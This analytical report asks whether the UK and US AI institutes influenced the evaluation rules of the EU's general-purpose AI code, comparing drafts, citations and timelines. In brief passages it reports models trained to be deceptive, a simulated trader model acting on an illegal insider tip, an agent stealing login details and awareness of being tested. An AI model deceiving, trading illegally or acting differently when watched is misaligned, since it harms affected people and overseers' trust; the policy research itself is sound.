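# Did the UK and US AI institutes shape the evaluation rules in the EU's general-purpose AI code?

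## The code, the institutes and how influence can be tested

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for AI companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Independent experts wrote it, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to the most advanced models. It contains the rules on model evaluation, which means testing what a model can do, what it tends to do and what happens when people use it. Companies that follow this chapter must test to a certain standard, bring in outside testers in some cases and give those testers access to the model.

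In late 2023, the British and American governments each set up an institute to test advanced AI. The EU's drafters started in autumn 2024, so they could borrow from the institutes' work. It is hard to establish whether they did, because companies, academics and other international bodies were also writing about evaluation in those months, and the Act had already settled part of the code's content.

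### What the AI Act requires

The Act places heavier duties on providers of models with systemic risk. A provider is a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm, such as harm to public health or security, that is specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computation. Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, a policy brief for the think tank Interface, put the number of models above that threshold at roughly 33. The safety chapter's drafters had assumed that the chapter would apply to only 5 to 15 companies.

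These companies have four duties, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces in full. Providers must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. The code's evaluation rules all come from Article 55(1)(a), which requires testing "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

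No European body had written any such protocols. Normally the Commission would ask the European standards organisations for a harmonised standard, a technical document that gives companies that follow it a legal presumption of compliance. The Commission had made no such request for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that the Parliament's staff keep up to date. Article 55(2) allows providers to rely on a code of practice in the meantime. The drafters therefore had to decide what the phrase about standardised protocols meant without any European protocols to draw on.

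Article 56(1) instructs the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers under the Act, to help create codes of practice "taking into account international approaches", and the European Commission's *Recital 116* repeats the phrase. The duty formally falls on the AI Office, but the Office appointed the drafters and ran the process, and the drafters accepted the duty as their own. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* cites Article 56(1) in its list of what informed them. The duty is still a loose one, because drafters can take an approach into account and reject it, and the G7's principles are as much an international approach as anything from the UK or US.

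### The drafting

The AI Office opened the drafting process on 30 September 2024 with an online plenary of nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, civil society groups, rightsholders and academics. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a March 2025 page on the procedure, describes four working groups, each led by chairs and vice-chairs whom the AI Office had picked from independent experts. The chairs wrote the drafts, and participants commented in meetings or in writing, usually within about two weeks.

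Some participants had better access than others. Providers of general-purpose models met the chairs in their own workshops, the first on 23 October 2024 and the fourth planned for late March 2025. EU member states followed the work through the AI Board, the committee of their representatives. The AI Office also invited public bodies "from all over the world" that work on risk assessment for these models, but only as observers. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) still invited observers to comment on the first draft by 28 November, on the same platform as everyone else.

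| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2024 | Opening plenary |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text |

The chairs produced the first draft only six weeks after the opening plenary, basing it on an earlier public consultation and the first provider workshop. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 56* gives 2 May 2025 as the Act's deadline for a finished code, and the drafters missed it by nearly ten weeks. If there had been no code by 2 August, the Commission could have imposed its own common rules. People writing under such pressure tend to reuse existing material. The time pressure is therefore a reason to expect that the drafters borrowed from someone, but it doesn't show from whom.

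### What force the code has

Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show the Commission some other adequate way of meeting its duties under the Act. The European Commission (2025) promised to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they follow the code, so in practice it will judge them against the wording of the code's evaluation rules. The Commission and the AI Board confirmed the code as an adequate tool for showing compliance shortly before the Act's duties took effect on 2 August 2025. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, made the stronger claim that signatories enjoy a "presumption of conformity", but according to the European Parliament's note, only harmonised standards carry that presumption.

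Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first signatories on 1 August 2025. The running list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI appears separately because it signed only the safety chapter. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign. Many of the companies on the list are small firms to which the safety chapter will probably never apply.

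For the first year, the Commission could not punish these providers, as its powers over them began on 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, demand access to a model to evaluate it, order a provider to reduce a risk, fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or have the model withdrawn from the market, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The AI Office says it prefers to begin with technical discussions, but Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions about Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. By late November the Commission was also pressing OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents and of how they had changed their risk assessments in response,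 according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### The institutes and the Network

The UK government launched its AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, at the end of the international AI safety summit it had hosted. The institute was a permanent successor to a temporary unit, the Frontier AI Taskforce. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023), its founding paper, said it would evaluate advanced AI systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between governments, companies and the public. The institute "is not a regulator", according to the paper, and it would not certify any system as safe or be responsible for decisions to release one. But the department wanted the institute's research to inform international policymaking,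 and saw a role for government in "supporting greater standardisation" of evaluation, which is close to what Article 55 presupposes. In February 2025, between the second and third drafts of the code, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), the minister responsible, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. SC Magazine UK reported that the institute has belonged to the Cabinet Office since a reorganisation in 2026.

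The US AI Safety Institute dates from the same month. It sits within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that produces measurement standards and technical guidance and does not regulate. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* grouped it with the British institute and a Singaporean one as new public bodies whose task was to test empirically for threats from AI. The US institute's guidance is voluntary. In June 2025 the US government renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Part of its mission, which Prović quotes, is now to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies". The EU published the final code about five weeks later, so anything the drafters took from the US institute very probably dates from before the change.

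The International Network of AI Safety Institutes connects these bodies with their counterparts in other countries, such as Canada and Singapore. Governments agreed to create it in May 2024, according to press reports listed in Cliffipedia's *AI Safety Institute*, and it began work in November 2024, the month of the code's first draft. It is a forum for coordination and has no power over its members or over companies. But the AI Office, which organised the drafting of the code, belongs to it alongside the British and American institutes, so ideas could have passed between them in either direction. If a joint Network document resembles the code, the resemblance may therefore come from the European members' contributions to that document.

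### Three explanations for a likeness

If a rule in the code closely resembles something the UK institute had published, one explanation is transfer, meaning that the drafters took the rule's content from the institute's publications or practice. They might have read a document or heard from someone who knew how the institute worked. In that case, the rule would be missing or different without the institute.

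Another possible explanation is parallel development. The community of people who think about evaluating advanced AI is small, and the drafters and the institutes may have reached similar positions because they drew on the same experts and papers. Prović comes close to this view, describing an "almost remarkable consensus" on how to govern the most capable models and arguing that the code adds legal weight to existing norms. Prović was a policy officer at the AI Office when the brief appeared, and a Commission official has some interest in presenting the code as uncontroversial. The documents behind the supposed consensus include the G7's Hiroshima Process, the safety commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, the UK's guidance on emerging safety processes and NIST's risk management framework. The UK guidance comes from the government that founded the UK institute, and NIST houses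 the US one. Because the consensus rests partly on British and American government papers, parallel development can't be fully separated from British and American influence.

The remaining possibility is that the rule came from somewhere else. The Act is the obvious candidate, since the code exists to implement it. The rule could also have come from academic research or company policies. Prović notes that the safety framework each signatory must adopt mirrors documents OpenAI and Anthropic had already written for themselves. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, a Washington think tank's analysis of the first draft, adds the OECD and the international standards bodies, and traces the Act's inspiration to the G7. In the third draft, the drafters give a similarly broad account of their sources, mentioning the literature on AI governance, industry best practice and international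 approaches in the same sentence.

### Why likeness proves little, and what would prove more

The UK institute planned from the start to attack AI systems to find the limits of their safeguards, and the code includes adversarial testing among its evaluation methods. This match is not evidence that the code borrowed from the institute, because Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act explicitly requires adversarial testing. The drafters would have had to include it even if the institute had never existed. The same caution applies to outside testing, which Recital 114 of the Act already mentions.

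A similarity between the code and an institute's work is evidence of transfer only to the extent that transfer makes it more likely. Suppose contact with the institute made a rule certain to appear in the code. If nine in ten competent drafters would have written that rule unprompted, finding it there raises the odds of transfer by only a ninth. If one in twenty would have, finding it multiplies the odds by twenty. These figures are invented, but they show why one unusual detail is stronger evidence than a page of common-sense rules that both texts share. Selection is also a problem, because the institutes published so much and the code is so long that anyone who looks for matches will find some.

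Five tests help to separate the explanations, and each provision has to face all of them.

Explicit citation comes first because it is the easiest to check. If the drafters name an institute's document as the source of a rule, there is little doubt about where the rule came from. But they can also name a body for other reasons. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) shows that Measure 2.1 mentions the Network as a body whose future guidance companies should consult when they identify risks. This mention is a sign of respect for the Network but is not evidence of who thought of the measure. The absence of a citation is only weak evidence against transfer, since rules of this kind seldom cite their sources.

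Distinctive wording means a coined term, an unusual number or an odd grouping of items that appears in both texts. It suggests borrowing because two groups of drafters are unlikely to choose it independently. Terms such as "red teaming" (another name for adversarial testing) or "state of the art" are used across the field, so finding them in both texts doesn't show where the wording came from.

A provision passes the timing test if the institute's text came before the draft in which the provision first appears. The AI Safety Institute (2024) published its approach to evaluations on 9 February 2024, nine months before the first draft, so it could have influenced any part of the code. A document from January 2025 could have influenced changes between the second and third drafts, but nothing already in the second. The date on a document can be later than its first publication. For example, the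 UK institute's founding paper went to Parliament in November 2023, but the online version is dated January 2024, when it was updated. An institute may also have used a method, or shown it to others, well before describing it in public. A provision that fails the timing test can therefore still count as a case of transfer, but only with good evidence of private contact.

Another test is whether there was a known channel, meaning an identifiable way the idea could have travelled, such as an observer's comment, a Network meeting or a drafter's earlier career. There were many such channels, and some were open for every provision. Foreign public bodies could comment on the whole first draft, and anyone could read what the institutes put online. Channels this broad cannot explain why one provision resembles an institute's work and another does not. A channel is informative when it connects a particular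 person or meeting to a particular rule.

Finally, another source may explain a rule better than an institute's work does. The Act, a company's safety policy or an academic paper may contain the same idea earlier or in closer wording. The companies also had their own workshops with the chairs, which gave them better access than any observer had. If a rival source is both earlier and closer, the case for transfer from the institute fails. If it fits about equally well, parallel development is the simpler explanation, unless a citation or distinctive wording points to the institute.

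The timing and channel tests can mostly only rule out transfer. Citation and wording can provide evidence for it, and the strength of that evidence depends on the search for rival explanations. If a provision has the right date and an open channel but no other sign of its origin, whether it was transferred remains undecided, however similar the two texts look.

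## What the drafters wrote about the institutes

The drafters mention the AI safety institutes in all three drafts of the code and in the final text, always in passing. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* by Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues (2024) contains the first mentions. The same group repeated one of them and added another in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). Both remain in the third draft, which the European Commission published in March 2025. The final chapter, published by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) as part of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, mentions the institutes once.

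| Text | Place | Role of the institutes |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Drafting principle II | Developers of "standards or metrics" to take into account |
| First draft | Conclusion | Contributors whose input the drafters want |
| Second draft | Drafting principle 2 | Same as in the first draft |
| Second draft | Measure 10.8 | The Network as a possible channel for sharing tools |
| Third draft | Drafting principle 2 | Same as in the first draft |
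| Third draft | Measure II.4.10 | The Network as a possible channel for sharing tools |
| Final text | Measure 2.1 | The Network as a possible source of information on risks |

None of these passages credits an institute with a way of testing models.

### The principle on standards and metrics

Each draft begins with a plan that lists the principles the drafters meant to follow. One principle covers the international approaches mentioned in Article 56(1), which the drafters describe as "including standards or metrics developed by AI Safety Institutes, or standard-setting organisations". The Act does not name the institutes there, so including them was the drafters' interpretation. The phrase is already in the first draft, which is good evidence that the drafters knew of the institutes' work early and intended to look at it. It does little to show that the British or American institute shaped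 any particular rule, because the principle cites no document and the phrase covers the Singaporean institute equally.

The drafters rewrote most of the measures over the next four months but left this phrase unchanged. The same plan lists sources that the code could refer to to stay up to date, such as incident databases, risk registers, consensus standards and guidance from the AI Office. None of the three drafts includes the institutes on that list. The final chapter opens with its objectives and has no drafting plan, so it omits the principle. The omission may mean little, because the plan was there to explain unfinished drafts to the people commenting on them.

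The conclusion of the first draft, from November 2024, separates what the drafters had already used from what they still wanted. They say they had used the AI Act, nearly 430 consultation responses, the provider workshop, existing best practices and a set of international approaches. The named approaches are the G7's code of conduct, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit, and the Bletchley Declaration, a joint statement by the governments at the UK's 2023 summit. The last two came out of British summit diplomacy. The drafters also list "outputs from relevant government and standard-setting bodies", which would cover the institutes' publications, but they don't name any. They name the institutes only among the groups they still hoped to hear from, alongside civil society, academia and industry.

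Several broader phrases could also include the institutes. The first draft required companies to state when "relevant government actors" would have a say in releasing a model. The second draft allowed "government bodies" to serve as outside assessors. The third draft required a company's limits on acceptable risk to align with best practices endorsed by widely recognised international institutions or groups of experts. In each case, the drafters could just as naturally have had the AI Office, the OECD or a national cybersecurity agency in mind.

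### The Network

In the first draft, the drafters asked companies to make their evaluation tools and best practices widely available, and added an open question about which channels and organisations could help. Five weeks later, with the Network now running, they answered in the second draft that the AI Office could organise the sharing or designate another public organisation to do it, "e.g. the international network of AI Safety Institutes". Until one of these bodies did so, companies were to use industry organisations that did not shut out competitors.

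The third draft keeps the example but makes the duty around it stricter. The second draft encouraged companies to arrange the sharing themselves if no public body did, while the third requires larger companies to do so when it is necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. The Network's role stays the same, except that the third draft describes it as an initiative the AI Office might "endorse" rather than an organisation it might "designate".

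In both drafts, the tools and practices would come from the companies. The second draft suggested that each larger company aim to share its guidance with ten other parties. The Network would help pass this material on to smaller developers, outside evaluators and academics. The measure therefore gives the institutes a part in spreading the companies' methods, whereas this report asks whether the institutes influenced the code.

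Measure 2.1 of the final text makes the Network's role in identifying risks depend on the AI Office's endorsement. Because the Office belongs to the Network, the Commission both contributes to the Network's work and decides whether companies must take it into account. Other parts of the code cover how to test for the risks.

### A report with a link to the UK institute

One document the drafters cite, the International AI Safety Report, has a direct connection to the UK institute, which provided its secretariat. The report is a survey of the science of AI risk by a large panel of independent experts, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, who also led one of the code's working groups. According to the second draft, one consideration in choosing the list of systemic risks was whether major international frameworks already recognised a risk. The draft's four examples of such frameworks are the report's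 interim edition and documents from the G7, the UN and the OECD. The third draft adopts the 2025 edition's definition of a "fully open" model, quoting it with attribution, and notes that its own definition of "open-weight" matches the report's.

These citations show that the drafters knew of a report the UK institute had helped to produce and were willing to name it. They openly used it only to support a list of risks and to settle two terms about how companies release models. Neither use concerns how to run an evaluation, and the institute's staff organised the report but were not the source of its conclusions.

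### The chairs' closing statement

The nine chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter published a statement with the final text, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces that statement. In it they praise the UK institute for its recruitment but don't mention its methods. The praise shows that they thought well of the institute as an organisation. The omission is only weak evidence that they didn't draw on its methods, since people don't normally list their sources in a statement of this kind.

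### What an acknowledged source looks like

The code's security rules, which protect models against theft, show how the drafters wrote when they relied openly on someone else's work. In the first draft, they listed only general protections, such as access controls and screening for insider threats, and asked which cybersecurity standards should apply. In the second, they specified that companies would protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark".

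RAND, an American research organisation, published a report on securing model weights in 2024. It sets out five security levels, ranked by the attackers each is meant to withstand. The drafters describe the third level, SL3, as protection against well-resourced and highly motivated non-state attackers, including insiders. They encourage companies that expect attacks from states to aim for SL4 or above.

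The measures underneath are even more specific. They cite SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls for American federal agencies, often by individual control number. For testing a company's defences, the draft lists CA-2(1) on independent assessors, CA-8(2) on red-team exercises, RA-5(11) on public channels for reporting weaknesses, and IR-4(14) on a security operations centre. Each has a close counterpart in the draft's own list of measures, and the citations show directly where this part of the code came from.

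The third draft made RAND's SL3 security level an explicit minimum. In response to complaints that the second draft was too prescriptive, the drafters turned the individual protections into examples and let companies choose how to reach that level. This made the RAND scale more important. The final text still names RAND's report.

The drafters also cited sources on subjects other than security. The second draft's measure on dividing responsibility inside a company links to a model from the Institute of Internal Auditors, a professional body. Under the third draft, a company is presumed to have met that measure if it follows the same model, one of two international standards on risk management, or the relevant part of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The copyright rules cite a numbered internet standard for the files that tell web crawlers which pages to avoid. The rule on disclosing outside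 influence over release decisions cites Outcome 3.VIII of the commitments from the Seoul summit.

The NIST references are clear evidence that American government standards shaped the code's rules on security and company governance, but not that the US institute shaped its rules on evaluation. SP 800-53 first appeared in 2005 and the risk management framework in January 2023, both before NIST had the US institute.

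### The silence in the evaluation rules

No evaluation provision in the three drafts or the final text cites a method from an institute. The second draft lists suitable kinds of test, from question sets to studies of how much a model helps a human user, but gives no source for them or for its techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

The drafters cited outside documents for security, company governance, copyright and release decisions, so the fact that codes seldom cite their sources does little to explain their silence about the institutes. The habits of one working group don't explain it either, because the second draft named four international documents alongside its list of systemic risks, a subject close to evaluation.

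Haste is not a convincing explanation either. The drafters said they had little time between the first and second drafts, but the third draft appeared about three weeks later than expected, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. In that draft, they added references to NIST and international standards but none to an institute's evaluation work.

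A better reason to discount the silence is that most of the citations are there to show companies how they can comply. The drafters explain in the third draft that they included references to risk management standards because stakeholders had often asked which existing standards would count. A RAND security level or a numbered NIST control suits this purpose, because a company can work towards it and an auditor can check the result. By early 2025 the institutes had mostly published research, draft guidance and descriptions of their own practice. The drafters could have learned a good deal from these documents without finding anything in them that a company could be told to meet.

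The drafters do not cite anyone else in the evaluation rules either, although companies and academic researchers had been developing the listed types of test for years. These ideas must have come from somewhere. If the drafters would have left out the source whoever it was, the lack of a citation does not show whether an idea came from an institute, a company or a university.

The drafters chose an outside standard for evaluation on one point, scientific rigour, and they took it from academic peer review rather than the institutes. In the first draft, they asked what the "gold standard" of rigour should be. They also asked which security standards to apply, for which they chose RAND and NIST. In the second draft, they said that companies should aim to have their key results on the most severe risks reviewed as thoroughly as a submission to a major machine learning conference. The third draft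 made this a firmer requirement for results reported to the AI Office. The drafters commented there that existing scientific and engineering standards "might not be flawless" but were a suitable place to start.

The drafters made a similar choice when they defined a "state-of-the-art" evaluation. In the second draft, a method qualified if most AI safety researchers would accept it as among the best available. In the third, it qualified if industry consensus supported it or the AI Office had confirmed it in guidance. Researchers at the institutes would have counted under the second draft's definition, but only as members of a much larger community. The drafters had promised in their drafting principle to consider the institutes' "standards or metrics", and these two definitions were natural places to use them. Their choices suggest that they either knew of no institute standard that was ready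 to use or preferred not to rely on one.

The drafters are unlikely to have adopted an institute's document as a benchmark for evaluation in the way they adopted RAND's levels for security, because they would probably have named it. The contrast with the security rules is much weaker evidence against the borrowing of ideas, such as a technique or a condition for good testing, which the drafters could have taken from an institute and put into their own words.

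### How the drafters explained their changes

In the second and third drafts, most commitments are followed by notes explaining what the drafters changed and why. These notes are the closest the drafts come to a running record of influence. The drafters say that most changes to the evaluation rules in the second draft responded to requests for clearer definitions of terms such as "scientific rigour". For identifying and analysing risks, they say they aimed to stay close to existing risk management standards. The notes on outside assessment describe a dispute between model providers, who worried about strict mandates while the market for evaluators was still young, and other participants, who pressed for mandatory testing before release.

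In the third draft, the drafters removed numerical performance targets from many of the evaluation measures, usually because companies could have met the numbers without doing the work well. They dropped one target for the engineering hours spent drawing out a model's abilities because it did not suit the size and structure of many providers. They added qualifications for evaluators and more detail on access after participants complained that the second draft was vague. Again, none of the notes on these changes mentions an institute.

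Taken at face value, the notes describe a text shaped by argument among companies, civil society and academics, which the drafters adjusted between rounds. The notes are useful for tracing changes between drafts but much less useful for tracing where the rules came from, because many of the basic ideas, including the list of test types, were already in the first draft, which has no such notes. The drafters explain that draft with a general list of sources in its conclusion.

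The institutes may also have sent comments that the notes don't attribute to them. The drafters received 354 responses to the first draft and 336 to the second, and they call the respondents "stakeholders", sometimes singling out providers or small companies. If the UK or US institute commented as an observer, the drafters would most likely have included its comments in "stakeholder feedback". A submission from either institute proposing a rule before it appeared in the next draft would be far stronger evidence of transfer than any mention of the institutes in the drafts.

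## The kinds of test, their timing and the risks they cover

The final code gives eight examples of evaluation methods, and seven of them were already in the first draft, in the same order. Sub-Measure 10.2 of the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists question-and-answer sets, benchmarks, red-teaming, human uplift studies, model organisms, simulations and "proxy evaluations for classified materials". The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* repeats the list word for word. The third draft, published by the European Commission, adds "task-based evaluations" after the question sets. Measure 3.2 of the final text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, keeps that version.

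The drafters rewrote almost all the text around the list. In the second draft, they ruled out saturated benchmarks, on which models already score close to the maximum, and suggested that 80% of the evaluations for the highest tier of risk should be state of the art. In the third, they dropped that target and let companies stop at a simple test if it clearly ruled out a risk. The final measure also requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, an idea from Sub-Measure 10.7 of the first draft. The eight methods remained examples throughout, so companies may use others.

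The list was nearly complete in the first draft, so most of it must come from what the drafters already knew by mid-November 2024. The UK institute had published its approach to evaluations nine months earlier.

### The UK institute's four techniques

In that paper, the AI Safety Institute (AISI) named four techniques and said it might use others. AISI later described the paper as a list of the tests it was developing and the risks it would measure.

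| Method in the code | What testers do | Closest item in the UK paper |
|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer sets | Put fixed questions to a model and mark the answers | Question sets |
| Task-based evaluations | Give the model a job and check whether it finishes | Agent evaluations |
| Benchmarks | Score models on a standard set of problems | No separate item |
| Red-teaming | Try to make the model misbehave or show dangerous abilities | Red-teaming by subject experts |
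| Human uplift studies | Measure how much a model helps people with a harmful task | Human uplift evaluations |
| Model organisms | Train a model to have a bad trait, such as deceptiveness, and study it | None |
| Simulations | Place the model in an artificial setting and watch what it does | A demonstration only |
| Proxy evaluations | Test open knowledge that stands in for secret knowledge | None |

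Three of the institute's four techniques appear in the first draft, but two of them are weak evidence of borrowing. The AI Act already required adversarial testing, and question sets are among the simplest ways to test a language model. The institutes' Network, since renamed NAAIMES, expects new outside evaluators to start with automated tests of this kind (NAAIMES, 2026).

Human uplift studies are a more specific match. The institute wanted to compare what bad actors could do using AI with what they could do using existing tools such as internet search. On another page, AISI uses the code's exact phrase, "human uplift studies", and likens them to randomised controlled trials with novices or computer science undergraduates, though in the February 2024 paper it called them "human uplift evaluations". OpenAI and RAND also published studies of this type, on biological attacks, in January 2024,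 so the drafters could have learned of the method from any of the three.

The institute's fourth technique was to evaluate AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision. Its paper discussed agents at length, including an example in which an agent tried to steal a student's login details. But the first draft's list omits agent evaluations. It is hard to see why the drafters would have left out one of the paper's four headings if they had been working from it.

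The drafters later came closer to the institute's list. In the second draft, they mentioned "agentic evaluations" as a thorough follow-up to cheaper tests, and in the third they added task-based evaluations to the main list. By then the institute had published results of this kind. AISI (2024) reported in May on tests of models' cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities, and one of its three measures was whether a model completed a task such as a coding challenge. The drafters could therefore have taken the idea from the institute. But it could also have come from METR, a research organisation that was already testing agents in 2023 and that the institute itself had relied on for its demonstration of the login theft. The drafters don't explain the addition in their note on the changes, so its origin is unclear.

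The two texts also recommend a similar order of work. The institute described automated tests as broad but shallow tools that could guide deeper investigation. The drafters suggested in the second draft that companies start with literature reviews or open benchmarks and then move on to agent evaluations or uplift studies. Anyone with a limited budget would probably choose the same order, so the similarity is weak evidence that the drafters took the idea from the institute.

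"Model organisms" is a much more distinctive term. It comes from biology, where researchers study fruit flies or mice to learn about other species. Researchers at Anthropic proposed the AI version in 2023, arguing for deliberately creating deceptive models to understand how deception arises. The UK institute's paper does not mention the idea, and in it the institute said that its evaluations focused on capabilities. The final code also covers propensities, meaning what a model tends to do, and model organisms are most useful for studying these. Company research explains this item better than the institute's work does.

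The institute had shown a simulation at the 2023 summit. Its partner Apollo Research, a safety organisation, made a model act as a stock trader for an imaginary company and gave it an illegal insider tip. The model acted on the tip 70% of the time. But the institute presented this as a demonstration of risk and said the summit demonstrations were not meant as robust evaluation research. It has since made simulations part of its regular testing. In 2026 it reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its multi-step simulated cyber-attacks, but that work came too late to influence the code.

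### Proxy evaluations for classified materials

The drafters never explain the phrase "proxy evaluations for classified materials", but it points to a practical problem. To check whether a model can supply secret knowledge about nuclear weapons, a tester needs the right answers, which most testers are not allowed to know. They can instead ask the model about related knowledge that is not secret and treat the score as a rough guide.

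The best-known test built on a similar idea is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a public set of multiple-choice questions released by researchers in March 2024. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) describes it as a "proxy evaluation for hazardous knowledge", which is close to the code's wording. However, that report dates from July 2025, eight months after the code's phrase appeared in the first draft. Hazardous knowledge also differs from classified material, since much of it is in the open scientific literature.

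Companies use proxies for dangerous materials as well as for secret ones. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes private tests of laboratory work that involve harmful biological agents or substitutes for them. Doing well on a proxy does not prove that a model can do the real task. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this point about WMDP's chemistry questions, which test knowledge rather than the ability to develop or use a weapon.

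The phrase is unlikely to have come from the UK institute's published approach, which contains nothing like it. The institute kept the details of its methods confidential. As part of a government, it could also work directly with secret material more easily than a company could, so it had less need of a proxy than people without access to such material.

A company working with a government laboratory would fit the phrase better. In November 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had been working since April with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the American nuclear stockpile, to test whether its models would reveal sensitive nuclear information. In such an arrangement, officials can run the real test in a secure setting, while the company needs an unclassified version for everyday use. But the disclosure came in the same month as the first draft, and only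 the general fit connects it to the drafters' wording. The drafters could also have coined the phrase themselves.

### The four specified risks

Appendix 1.4 of the final code lists four risks that every signatory must assess. The first draft listed six. In the second draft, the drafters merged automated AI research into loss of human oversight, which left five. By the final text, they had also removed large-scale discrimination. The table compares the final four with three earlier lists.

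| Final code | AI Act, recital 110 | UK institute, February 2024 | OpenAI, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | All four | Chemical and biological only | All four |
| Loss of control | Problems of control and self-replication | Autonomous systems | Model autonomy |
| Cyber offence | Offensive cyber capabilities | Cyber offence | Cybersecurity |
| Harmful manipulation | Disinformation | Part of its work on autonomous systems | Persuasion |

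The UK institute's priorities overlap with all four risks, but less closely than the other two lists do. They left out radiological and nuclear weapons, and treated a model's ability to persuade or deceive people as part of autonomy. The US institute's work matches the four risks less well. Its main published tests by the end of 2024 were two joint tests with the UK institute, on OpenAI's o1 and an Anthropic model, both of which AISI lists. They covered biology, cyber capabilities, and software and AI development, but not manipulation. The institutes published both results after the code's first draft.

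Recital 110 is the most likely source for most of the list. The drafters cite it in Appendix 1.4, and the final appendix reuses its wording on lowering barriers to entry for weapons development and on "operational use" in cyber-attacks. In the first draft, they also followed the recital in describing manipulation as a risk to "democratic values and human rights". EU governments had approved the text of the Act on 2 February 2024, a week before the UK institute published its approach, so the recital could not have come from that paper.

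The recital's wording is partly American. In July 2023, the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven AI companies to test for ways their systems might lower barriers to weapons development or help people find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The G7 adopted very similar wording that October, and the recital explicitly draws on international approaches. The US government therefore probably influenced the code's list of risks, but through the voluntary commitments, which predate both institutes.

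The choice of manipulation is harder to trace to the Act, which refers to disinformation, while the code's final definition covers distorting people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. Persuasion was one of four risk categories tracked under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the safety policy it published in December 2023, and the other three correspond to the rest of the code's list. Other companies' policies are less similar to the code. Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, but not persuasion.

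*Model evaluation for extreme risks*, an academic paper by Shevlane and colleagues published in May 2023, is an even earlier source. It listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber offence, weapons acquisition, persuasion and manipulation, long-horizon planning, and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it). All five appear in similar or identical words in the first draft's list of capabilities that could give rise to systemic risk. Two people who later led work on the code co-wrote the paper, as did others who took senior posts at the UK and US institutes. This is good evidence of parallel development, since the code and the institutes shared a source older than either.

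In the second draft, the drafters gave another reason for choosing a risk, that existing work had shown it could be assessed, at least in part. They credited this work to model providers, scientists and "other entities". The institutes would belong in the last group, so their tests may have helped to show that a risk was practical to assess, even if they weren't the reason anyone thought of it.

The Act limits systemic risk to dangers specific to the most capable models, and much weaker models can discriminate too, which is a sufficient reason for the drafters to have removed discrimination from their list. The removal might look like British influence because it followed a similar change in the UK. The UK institute had studied bias for one of its demonstrations at the November 2023 summit, finding that a model recommended a diplomatic career to a teenager with affluent parents 93% of the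 time and to one with less affluent parents only 13% of the time. In February 2025, before the drafters narrowed their list, the British government said that the renamed institute would no longer focus on bias. The final code still includes non-discrimination among the subjects that companies must consider when they look for further risks.

### When to test

The drafters' rule on testing during training has a much clearer origin. They proposed in Sub-Measure 11.2 of the first draft that companies collect evidence at regular milestones, such as "every four-fold increase in effective compute". Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in how efficiently developers use it.

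Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, adopted in September 2023, used the same interval. The company promised to test its models after every four-fold increase in effective compute, including during training, and also every three months. Other companies chose different intervals. OpenAI's framework set a two-fold increase, and Google DeepMind's aimed for six-fold. The UK institute's February 2024 paper has no such interval. The institute said only that it would test models before and after release, and it used training compute to help decide which models to test.

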